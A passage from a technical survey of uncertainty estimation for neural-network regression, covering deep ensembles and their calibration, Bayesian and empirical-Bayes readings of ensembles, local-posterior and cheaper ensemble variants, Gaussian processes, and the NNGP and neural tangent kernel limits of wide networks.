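The single Gaussian has a 90% interval from 25.6 to 48.4, which should leave 5% on each side. Under the mixture, a value has a 0.5% chance of falling below the interval and a 6.7% chance of falling above it, because the member with the highest mean is also the least certain. The difference is small for the interval as a whole, but it could matter to someone who cares about only one limit.

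The variance output is essential because it accounts for the noise in the data. A common shortcut is to train the networks on squared error and use only the spread of their outputs. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on a dataset of song release years, the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the targets.

### How many members, and at what cost

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few members. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the NLL fell from 0.96 with one network to 0.81 with five, but only to 0.79 with ten. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* gives five as the common choice.

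The mixture's NLL cannot exceed the average NLL of its members, because the loss is convex in the predicted density. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) calls this perhaps the most important property of deep ensembles. But the guarantee does not extend to the single Gaussian that replaces the mixture, and the best member or a larger network could still have a lower NLL than the mixture. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that one larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble gave about equally good uncertainty estimates, so some of the ensemble's benefit may come from extra capacity.

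Estimating the disagreement between members takes a larger ensemble than improving the mean does. The variance formula divides by $M$ rather than $M-1$, so the variance of the members' means is on average only 80% of its value for an unlimited ensemble with five members, and 95% with 20. The estimate is also noisy, with a relative error of about 71% with five members and 32% with 20 if the means are Gaussian.

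Adding members can also make calibration worse. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on QM9, a dataset of molecular energies. Going from one network to 20 cut the mean absolute error from 8.9 to 5.5 but raised the calibration error from 0.05 to 0.13. An identity for squared errors suggests why:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y-\mu_m)^2 = (y-\mu_*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 .$$

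The ensemble's squared error is lower than its members' average squared error by exactly the variance of the members' means. If each member's predicted variance matches its own squared error, the ensemble's variance should be lower than the members' average variance by the same amount. The mixture formula instead adds the variance of the means to that average, which makes the result too large by twice the variance of the means. An ensemble of well-calibrated members is therefore underconfident, at least on data like the training data. Rescaling the ensemble's variance using held-out data can correct much of this.

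Training takes $M$ times the computation of a single network. Each prediction takes $M$ passes, which is few compared with the thousands that MILE can require. Storage also grows in proportion to $M$ because the ensemble keeps every member's weights, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists this among the method's main drawbacks.

### Adversarial training and the bootstrap

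Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also included adversarial training as an optional part of the original method. At each step, it moves every input variable up or down by 1% of its range, whichever raises the loss, and trains on the altered example with the target unchanged, to make the predictions vary smoothly around the training points. It helped on images of handwritten digits, but it gave no significant benefit on the ten regression datasets, and on the ship-propulsion data it worsened a single network's NLL from −5.65 to −4.08.

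Deep ensembles omit the bootstrap, which older ensemble methods relied on. A bootstrap sample draws $N$ examples with replacement from a dataset of $N$, so it misses any particular example with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37%. Each member would therefore train on only about 63% of the distinct examples. The bootstrap is worthwhile for models that always give the same fit to the same data, since the members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks already differ because of their random initialization, and in the original experiments the bootstrap made the results worse.

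Without it, every member fits the same noisy targets. If the noise in the cubic pushes several neighbouring points upwards, all the members will bend upwards there, and their disagreement will not reflect the error. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) measured this effect by simulating new targets for a large protein dataset. With fewer than 5,000 examples, noise in the targets contributed more variance than randomness in training. The paper's method retrains the members on simulated targets, which adds the missing variance without discarding any inputs.

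Evidence from classification is more favourable to the plain ensemble. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained ensembles on many reweighted copies of each dataset to separate the uncertainty due to the choice of data from that due to the random seeds. On four tasks, the choice of data contributed between 0.21 and 0.55 times as much epistemic uncertainty as the seeds. The ratio was highest for the smallest dataset, 900 images of skin lesions, which fits the pattern in the protein simulation. Many tabular regression datasets have fewer than 5,000 examples, so a plain ensemble may well miss a large part of the uncertainty on them.

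### Why separate starts give different functions

A neural network's loss has many minima, and the starting weights largely determine which one gradient descent reaches. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) examined how much the resulting functions differ. They trained image classifiers from several random starts and compared them with networks sampled around a single solution. The sampling methods included dropout and Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last part of a training run, much as in SWAG.

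Networks sampled around one solution could have quite different weights and still make similar predictions. Separately trained networks had similar accuracy but disagreed much more often. The gap was large on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. The average divergence between the members' predicted probabilities was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.153 for networks from a single training run, and 0.034 for networks sampled from a Gaussian with independent weights.

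Two networks with equal loss can therefore compute different functions. Fort and colleagues found curved paths through weight space that connected two solutions with almost no loss of accuracy, but the predictions changed along the way. Random initialization and random shuffling both contributed to the diversity, but initialization contributed more.

This became the standard explanation for why ensembles tend to beat approximations that explore only one solution. The experiments were all in image classification, but the noisy cubic suggests how the explanation applies to regression. The data determine the curve inside the two intervals, while different initializations can lead to different curves in the gap. However, training does not ensure that these curves differ by the right amount. The members share an architecture, a dataset and a loss, so they can also share an error, as the ensembles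 of reward models did.

### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Averaging the predictions of $M$ trained networks has the same form as averaging over posterior samples in a Bayesian method, and Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that the two are approximately the same. Under the usual priors, most of the posterior probability lies near weights that fit the data well, so trained networks can stand in for posterior samples, and networks trained from different initializations cover several peaks of the posterior. In the previous section's comparison, ensembles matched HMC's predictions more closely than mean-field inference did, which supports this view.

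Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, show that ensemble members do not generally reach minima in proportion to the posterior mass around them. With long enough training, the probability that a member ends in a particular minimum is the probability that its random start lies in the region from which training leads to that minimum. If the posterior puts 90% of its mass around minimum A but only 30% of starts lead there, about 30% of members will end in A, even in an ensemble of a million. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is not a Bayesian procedure in any usual sense.

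Several modifications bring ensembles closer to the posterior. In 2020, Pearce and colleagues proposed pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior. Wild and colleagues add noise to the training steps and, in a second version, also make the members repel each other. Both versions converge to a well-defined target in theory, but neither was consistently better than a plain ensemble on eight UCI datasets.

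When a loss has far more minima than the ensemble has members, getting the long-run frequencies right makes little difference. In a toy loss with 2,000 minima, 16 of 20 members were each alone in their minimum, and the added noise only moved them around inside it.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend the opposite view. In empirical Bayes, one chooses the prior $\pi$ that gives the training data the highest marginal likelihood:

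$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}[p(D \mid \theta)].$$

Their argument is short:

1. The marginal likelihood is an average of likelihoods, so it cannot exceed the highest likelihood that any network achieves. It reaches that value only if the prior puts all its probability on networks that achieve it.
2. If every member of an ensemble achieves the highest likelihood, a prior with probability $1/M$ on each member is therefore optimal.
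3. Bayes' rule multiplies each member's prior probability by the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. The ensemble's average is then the exact Bayesian prediction, with no approximation.

Such a prior is a mixture of point masses. It is extremely strong because it gives zero probability to every network outside the ensemble. New data could shift weight between the $M$ members but could never make any other network plausible.

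One objection is that the proof works just as well for $M = 1$. A single trained network is then also an exact posterior, with the same marginal likelihood and no epistemic uncertainty, so the result does not explain why five networks are better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede much of this, noting that infinitely many priors are optimal by their criterion, that the criterion does not identify which of them gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that these priors arguably trivialise Bayesian inference.

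The requirement of equal likelihoods is also hard to meet. Suppose the average training NLLs of two members differ by only 0.01 on 1,000 examples. Their likelihoods then differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Bayes' rule would give almost all the weight to one member, while the ensemble weights them equally.

The assumption is even harder to satisfy in regression. As with the noisy cubic, the likelihood of a flexible network with a variance output may have no maximum. The small constant in the algorithm ensures that a maximum exists, but a network that reached it would be too overconfident to be useful, and no sensible training run reaches that maximum.

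The two results are compatible, because Wild and colleagues fix the prior in advance while Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues learn it from the data. The disagreement is mostly about whether a prior learned from the data should be called a prior. Since an ensemble's prior is not a belief someone could have stated before seeing the data, the empirical Bayes result gives little reason to trust the ensemble's error bars where data are missing. The result is more useful for suggesting that a prior with some spread around each ensemble member might work better than one made of point masses.

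### Replacing each member with a local posterior

Jordahn and colleagues tested a closely related idea by replacing each trained network with an approximate posterior around it. They used two image datasets, a dataset of film-review sentences, and QM9, the only regression problem. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 30 networks and built ensembles with up to 20 of them.

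The local approximations were SWAG, a Laplace approximation for the last layer, and the same Laplace approximation reshaped by a normalising flow, a learned transformation that can make a Gaussian non-Gaussian. The comparison also included SWA, which keeps only the average of SWAG's recorded weights, so each member is still a single network. The table gives average ranks by log-likelihood on test data, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

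| Members | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The local posterior clearly helped a single network, but the advantage disappeared at around five members, and the plain ensemble ranked first with ten or more. Neither drawing more samples nor learning unequal weights for the members changed this. On the image datasets, shrinking the local posteriors almost always improved the score. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each local posterior separately, and members that are well calibrated on their own can make an underconfident ensemble.

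The regression results were different. With 20 members on QM9, the log-likelihood was 3.36 for the plain ensemble, 3.38 with SWAG and 3.39 with the flow, so local structure helped a little. But SWA did best, at 3.42. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better central weights rather than from a distribution around them.

Ensembles of local posteriors were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but in large ensembles this usually came with worse scores on familiar ones. SWAG also uses a lot of memory. A five-member ensemble with 100 recorded sets of weights per member, as in most of these experiments, needs about as much as 500 ordinary networks. When only one or two members are feasible, the last-layer approximation improves results with little overhead.

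MILE is also an ensemble of local posteriors, and it beat plain ensembles, though with tiny networks and without assuming that the posteriors are Gaussian. The weakness may therefore come from the crude approximations that Jordahn and colleagues tested, which is one of the explanations they suggest.

### Cheaper substitutes

Some substitutes for deep ensembles take less computation to train. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) describes two. Snapshot ensembles raise and lower the learning rate in cycles during one run and save intermediate networks. Fast geometric ensembling searches for further members near one trained network. Neither method trains each member from its own starting point. Fort and colleagues tested a sampler that uses similar cycles and found that its networks were significantly less diverse than separately trained ones.

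Other methods save memory by sharing weights. The simplest gives one network several output layers, or heads. If the shared layers map two inputs to the same features, each head makes the same prediction for both, so disagreement among the heads cannot capture uncertainty about whether the features are right.

In BatchEnsemble (Wen et al., 2020), all members use the same weight matrix in each layer, but each member rescales its rows and columns with two vectors of its own. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds 2,000 parameters to the million shared weights. The members can differ only through this rescaling, and each still needs its own forward pass. MIMO (Havasi et al., 2021) trains several subnetworks inside one network and gets all their predictions in a single forward pass, but the subnetworks have to divide the network's capacity between them.

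Distillation trains one network to reproduce the predictions of a full ensemble. This saves memory and computation at prediction time, but the ensemble must still be trained first. If the new network learns only the combined mean and variance, it cannot separate noise in the data from disagreement among the ensemble members. It also learns the ensemble's behaviour only at the inputs used for distillation, so its error bars may be too narrow elsewhere, even where the original members would disagree.

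## Gaussian processes and infinitely wide networks

The methods so far obtain a distribution over functions indirectly, by sampling a network's weights or training several copies. Gaussian process (GP) regression starts with a distribution over functions, and if the noise is Gaussian, Bayes' rule reduces to matrix algebra. As networks become very wide, a network with random weights approaches a GP, and training it by gradient descent approaches regression with a related kernel.

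### Predicting with a Gaussian process

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on the subject, defines a Gaussian process by one property: the function's values at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$ specify the process completely. The kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential,

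$$k(x,x') = \exp\Big(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where the length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far one must move before the function can change much.

Suppose the prior mean is zero and each target equals the function plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of the $n$ training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between the new input $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $y$ the vector of targets. The posterior for the function at $x_*$ is Gaussian with

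$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_* .$$

The variance $v$ is the epistemic part. The variance of a new observation is $v+\sigma^2$.

With one training point the matrices become single numbers. Let the prior variance be 1 everywhere, the noise variance 0.1, and the correlation between the function's values at the training input and the new input $\rho$. Then

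$$\mu = \frac{\rho}{1.1}\,y, \qquad v = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1.1}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the posterior variance is 0.26, and a training target of 2 gives a prediction of 1.64. At a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.99 and the same target gives a prediction of 0.18, so the posterior stays close to the prior.

The kernel determines which of these cases applies. For a new input 2 units away from the training point, a length-scale of 1 gives a correlation of 0.14 and a posterior variance of 0.98, while a length-scale of 4 gives a correlation of 0.88 and a variance of 0.29. The data are the same, so the difference in variance comes entirely from the prior.

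Once the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, the posterior variance $v$ depends only on where the inputs lie, not on the targets $y$. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.26 whether the training target is 2 or 200. This helps with planning, because one can compute how much a measurement would reduce the uncertainty before taking it. But a target of 200, which is extremely unlikely under a prior with a standard deviation of 1, does not widen the error bar. In practice, users fit the length-scale and the noise variance to the targets, so the targets affect the error bars indirectly.

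Bayesian linear regression gives the same predictions. If $f(x) = \phi(x)^{\top}w$ for a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$, and the weights $w$ have independent standard Gaussian priors, then $f$ is a GP with kernel $k(x,x') = \phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$. Choosing a kernel therefore amounts to choosing features, possibly infinitely many, and we can use the GP formulas without listing them.

### The cubic cost

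Exact GP regression on $n$ training points requires solving a linear system with an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. Memory grows with $n^2$, so the matrix for 100,000 points takes 80 gigabytes in double precision.

The most common way around this is to summarise the training set by $m$ well-chosen inducing points, which reduces the time to about $nm^2$. For 8,192 training points and 200 inducing points, this cuts the work by a factor of about 1,700, but the model loses any detail that the inducing points cannot represent. If there are few features, one can instead use the linear-regression form, whose matrix has only one row and one column per feature. Better hardware also helps. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) puts the usual limit for exact inference at a few thousand points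 but cites 2019 work that reached a million by spreading the computation over several GPUs.

### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\,\phi(a_j(x)),$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the input to unit $j$ and $\phi$ is the activation function. Draw every weight at random and independently, with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ for the output weights $v_j$ and $\sigma_b^2$ for the bias $b$. Each unit has its own weights, so the terms of the sum are independent and identically distributed. By the central limit theorem, their sum approaches a Gaussian as $N$ grows. The same argument applies to the vector of outputs at any finite list of inputs, and that is the definition of a GP. The covariance is

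$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(a(x))\,\phi(a(x'))].$$

Dividing the variance by $N$ is essential because the outputs would otherwise grow with the width, as they did with the standard Gaussian prior that gave a standard deviation of about 1,000.

Neal (1996) established this limit in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, having first described it in a 1994 technical report. The random functions can be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion, depending on the activation and the prior on the first-layer weights. Certain heavy-tailed priors on the output weights give a non-Gaussian limit. Neal's argument shows that the GP exists but does not give its kernel. Williams derived the kernel in closed form for particular priors and activations in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, which made exact prediction with an infinite network possible.

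Extending the result to deeper networks took another two decades. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri et al., 2017) takes the hidden layers to infinite width one after another, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs from the one before. In a real network every layer is finite, so the inputs to the second layer are only approximately Gaussian. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland et al., 2018) proves convergence to a Gaussian process when all the layers grow together, even at different rates. The proof requires an activation function that grows at most linearly, as ReLU and the other common choices do.

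The limit also approximates some finite networks well. Matthews and colleagues compared GPs with finite Bayesian networks, which they fitted by long-run sampling, and found close agreement on five of six datasets. The datasets and networks were small because the sampling was slow. They concluded that some published experiments in Bayesian deep learning would have given nearly the same results with a GP, and that researchers should routinely include one for comparison.

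Later work extended the limit to other architectures. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) lists convolutional, recurrent and self-attention networks among those with known GP limits. According to *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), the important condition is that the output weights are independent of the other weights.

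### The NNGP kernel, layer by layer

The kernel of this GP is the NNGP kernel, short for neural network Gaussian process. Lee, Bahri and colleagues compute it by following the covariance between two inputs through the network. For inputs with $d$ components, the first layer gives

$$K^{0}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x^{\top}x'}{d}.$$

Each hidden layer then applies the activation to a pair of correlated Gaussians and takes the average product:

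$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(u')], \qquad (u,u') \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, K^{l-1}\big),$$

where the covariance matrix of $(u,u')$ contains the previous layer's kernel values for the two inputs. This expectation depends on only three numbers, the two variances and the covariance. For ReLU it has a closed form,

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(u')] = \frac{s\,s'}{2\pi}\,\big((\pi-\theta)\cos\theta + \sin\theta\big),$$

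where $s$ and $s'$ are the standard deviations of $u$ and $u'$, and $\cos\theta$ is their correlation. For other activations a computer can fill in a lookup table once and reuse it for every pair.

In a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, two perpendicular inputs of equal length start with a correlation of 0. Their correlation rises to $1/\pi$, or 0.32, after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. As more layers are added, the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1, and the kernel can no longer distinguish them. Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that very deep kernels predicted well only if the weight and bias variances were close to the values at which this convergence is slowest. These variances act like the length-scale in an ordinary GP.

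### The neural tangent kernel

The NNGP describes an infinitely wide network before training, and conditioning it on data gives exact Bayesian inference for that network. Most people train networks by gradient descent instead, and a second kernel describes the result.

Let $g(x)$ again be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With learning rate $\eta$, it moves the weights according to

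$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\sum_i g(x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate $g(x)^{\top}\,d\theta/dt$. Substituting the first equation gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = g(x)^{\top}g(x').$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named $\Theta$ the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much correcting the network's error at one input changes its output at another. The equation holds for any network, but it is hard to solve because the gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel changes during training.

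### Why the kernel stays fixed at infinite width

The two-weight model $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ shows how much the kernel can change during training. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $(w_2x, w_1x)$, so $\Theta(x,x') = (w_1^2+w_2^2)\,xx'$. If the weights start at $(1,1)$ and training raises the slope from 1 to 4, the weights end at $(2,2)$ and the kernel goes from $2xx'$ to $8xx'$.

Now use $M$ such pairs and divide their sum by $\sqrt{M}$:

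$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}w_{2,m}\,x, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(w_{1,m}^2+w_{2,m}^2\big)\,xx'.$$

If the weights start as standard Gaussians, the average in the kernel is close to 2, whatever the draw. With 10,000 pairs, raising the slope from 1 to 4 moves a typical weight by only about 0.015, because the movements all push the output in the same direction. Their effects on the kernel mostly cancel, so the kernel changes by less than 0.1%.

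Jacot and colleagues proved in general that, as the hidden layers widen, the NTK at the random start approaches a fixed kernel that does not depend on the draw, and it stays there throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, for squared loss and a small enough learning rate, a network of width $n$ stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of its first-order expansion around the starting weights. In their experiments, the change in the kernel shrank faster, at nearly $1/n$.

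They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its outputs closely followed those of the linear model. The approximation gets worse as the dataset grows, so a network wide enough for a few hundred examples may be too narrow for many thousands.

Scaling up a model's output can also produce this behaviour. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model with adjustable parameters trains like its linear expansion if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor, because the parameters then barely need to change.

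### Training to convergence gives kernel regression

With a fixed kernel the equation becomes linear and has an exact solution. Let $X$ denote the training inputs, so that $\Theta(X,X)$ is the matrix of NTK values between them. The outputs at the training inputs follow

$$f_t(X) = y + e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\,\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

The error shrinks at different speeds along different eigenvectors of $\Theta(X,X)$. When $\eta t$ reaches 1, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 has almost vanished, while 90% of the error remains along one with eigenvalue 0.1. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, since the slow directions are more likely to contain noise.

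If the matrix is invertible and training continues to convergence, the output at a new input is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

This is kernel regression on the difference between the targets and the network's initial outputs. It is also the posterior mean of a GP with the NTK as its kernel, no observation noise, and the random initial function $f_0$ as its prior mean. Anyone who can compute the kernel can predict the outcome of training without training a network.

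### Training the last layer or all of them

The NNGP kernel corresponds to training only the last layer, and the NTK to training all the layers. The recursion for the NTK makes the relation explicit. It starts from $\Theta^0 = K^0$ and continues with

$$\Theta^{l}(x,x') = K^{l}(x,x') + \Theta^{l-1}(x,x')\,\dot K^{l}(x,x'), \qquad \dot K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(u')],$$

where $\phi'$ is the derivative of the activation and $(u,u')$ has the same distribution as before. In the output layer, the term $K^l$ comes from the gradients of the last layer's weights and the other term from the layers below.

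Freezing the lower layers at their random initial values removes the second term and leaves the NNGP kernel. The network is then exactly linear in its trained weights, and in the infinite-width limit, each training run that reaches zero loss produces one random draw from the NNGP's noiseless posterior. Lee, Xiao and colleagues show that this Bayesian interpretation no longer holds when all the layers are trained. The variance across networks trained this way follows a formula, examined in the next section, that combines the two kernels.

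The two kernels can differ considerably. The table continues the example of two perpendicular inputs, with ReLU, $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases. The last two columns are calculated with the formula for one training point, using kernels rescaled to a prior variance of 1, and a noise variance of 0.1.

| Hidden layers | Correlation, NNGP | Correlation, NTK | Posterior variance, NNGP | Posterior variance, NTK |
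|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

With ten hidden layers, the training point provides strong evidence about the output at the new input under the NNGP, but very little under the NTK. Both kernels come from the same architecture with the same random weights, so "the uncertainty of an infinitely wide network" is ambiguous unless one specifies the kernel.

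### Noisy targets and a random prior mean

The equivalence between training and GP regression is awkward to use for two reasons. First, it assumes noiseless targets. A wide network trained to convergence passes through every training point, so on the noisy cubic it fits noise with a standard deviation of 3. Second, the prior mean is the function that the random starting weights compute. Where the kernel links the new input only weakly to the data, the second term in the formula for $f_\infty$ is small, so the trained network's output stays close to its random starting value.

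Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, close both gaps. For the noise, they penalise the distance between the weights and their starting values $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac12\sum_i\big(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\big)^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

In a wide network, the output is linear in $\theta-\theta_0$, with the gradients $g(x)$ as features. Minimising this loss is then Bayesian linear regression with a standard Gaussian prior on $\theta-\theta_0$ and a noise variance of $\beta$. The trained network outputs

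$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\big(\Theta(X,X)+\beta I\big)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

which is the GP posterior mean with observation noise. For the cubic, $\beta$ would be 9. With a single training point, a kernel value of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the output at that point moves 91% of the way from its starting value to the target, instead of all the way.

Hu and colleagues proposed this penalty in 2020, but they assumed that the network stays close to its linear expansion during training. Earlier proofs of this rely on the training errors shrinking to zero, which the penalty prevents. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that the gradient of the penalised loss shrinks exponentially fast, so the weights move only a limited distance and the gap between the network and its expansion still falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The penalty has to pull the weights towards their starting values, because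 ordinary weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, drives the output of an infinitely wide network to zero everywhere.

For the prior mean, they train a shifted network,

$$\tilde f(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta) - f(x,\theta_0) + m(x),$$

where $m$ is any function the user chooses. Subtracting a fixed function does not change the gradients, so the kernel stays the same, but training now starts from $m$. In the infinite-width limit the result no longer depends on the random start. The cost is a second copy of the weights and one extra forward pass per prediction.

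A simpler idea is to initialize the last layer's weights to zero, so that the network initially outputs zero. This removes the random function, but it also makes the gradients of all the lower layers zero, and the kernel becomes the NNGP kernel instead of the NTK.

The prior mean $m$ can encode useful information about the target function. In one experiment, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained a network on one synthetic function and used it as the prior mean for a second function with the same slow oscillation but different fast oscillations. The error on the second function was lower than with a zero prior mean, and the improvement was largest with 20 or fewer training points.

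On kin8nm, a simulated robot-arm dataset with 8,192 examples, the combined method had an RMSE of 0.099, compared with 0.104 for an ensemble of five wide networks and 0.788 for a wide network without the penalty. A GP with a standard kernel and 200 inducing points did better than all of them, at 0.075. The paper reports that the exact version of this GP ran out of memory. The implementation was probably the cause, since the full matrix for 8,192 points takes about half a gigabyte and Adlam and colleagues ran exact GPs on the same data.

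This method's main limitation for uncertainty is that it supplies only the posterior mean. Computing the variance still requires the kernel matrix or some other algorithm. Whether all the layers contribute to the kernel also depends on the learning rates. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that in the standard parametrisation, with the same learning rate for every layer, the first layer and the biases stop contributing as the width grows.

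### The objection that a fixed kernel learns no features

Practitioners usually credit the success of deep learning to features, the useful internal descriptions of the input that hidden layers learn during training. A network whose kernel never changes learns no features. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call this a fatal weakness of the NTK as a model of practical networks. They demonstrate it with Word2Vec, a method that learns to place related words close together. In the NTK limit, the positions of the names of American cities and states remained essentially random after training, while networks that could learn features separated the two groups.

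Pretraining, which gives a network useful features before it learns its final task, therefore has no effect in this limit. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves that the problem persists with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's updates and train most modern networks.

Infinitely wide networks can learn features, depending on how their starting weights and learning rates scale with width. Yang and Hu studied a large family of these scalings and proved that, if training is stable and changes the function, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The standard scaling leads to a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu propose another that leads to feature learning, and in their tests this limit outperformed both the NTK and finite networks. However, its predictions no longer come from the GP formulas, so it loses the closed-form error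 bars.

The objection applies to the error bars as well as to the predictions. Suppose the target depends only on the first of two inputs, and a new case matches a training case in that input but differs by about two length-scales in the second. The squared exponential kernel gives a correlation of about 0.1 and a posterior variance of 0.99, although the training case already provides the target value. A model that had learned to ignore the second input would correctly give a small variance. An ordinary GP can partly achieve this by fitting a separate length-scale to each input, but the NNGP and NTK kernels have only the activation, the depth and a few variances to tune.

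Lee, Bahri and colleagues gave an early reply by comparing the NNGP with trained networks on image classification, treated as regression on the class labels. With 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the NNGP classified 55.7% of test images correctly and the best ReLU network 53.1%. They saw no clear advantage from learned features, but they tested only fully connected networks. Convolutional networks, where learned features seem to matter most, exceed 90% on the same images. Lee, Xiao and colleagues cite later results in which infinite networks matched or beat finite ones for many fully connected architectures but did worse than finite convolutional networks without pooling.

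Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes the claim that infinitely wide networks do worse because they cannot learn features. He argues that training can select the relevant features from the infinitely many fixed ones, with the same result as learning them. He also reports that NTKs did worse than finite networks even when he prevented the finite networks from learning features, so something else must explain part of the difference. He attributes it to the optimiser, because the usual theory assumes plain gradient descent. A new infinite-width limit based on Adam-like updates removed the gap in his experiments.

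This result does not contradict *Tensor Programs IVb*, since a model can perform well without learning features. But it is less helpful for uncertainty, because the formulas in this section are derived for plain gradient descent and do not directly apply to a limit with different updates. The experiments also compare only accuracy, so they do not show whether the error bars would be reliable.

The objection is strongest for images, language and transfer between tasks, where useful features differ greatly from the raw inputs. It is weaker for small tables of measurements, on which Adlam and colleagues found the NNGP competitive with deep ensembles and other standard methods. Several methods in a later section instead let an ordinary network learn its features first, then compute the kernel from the trained network's gradients.

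## What the spread of an ensemble measures

Many users treat the disagreement among an ensemble's members as epistemic uncertainty, and some think it approximates a Bayesian posterior variance. For infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, the ensemble variance and the posterior variance both have exact formulas, so we can check whether they agree.

### The variance across infinitely wide networks

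Training adds a correction to a network's random starting function $f_0$, and the NTK spreads this correction from the training inputs to other inputs. Let $a(x) = \Theta(X,X)^{-1}\Theta(X,x)$ be the weights that the output at $x$ gives to the training points. Then

$$f_\infty(x) = a(x)^{\top}y + \gamma(x), \qquad \gamma(x) = f_0(x) - a(x)^{\top}f_0(X).$$

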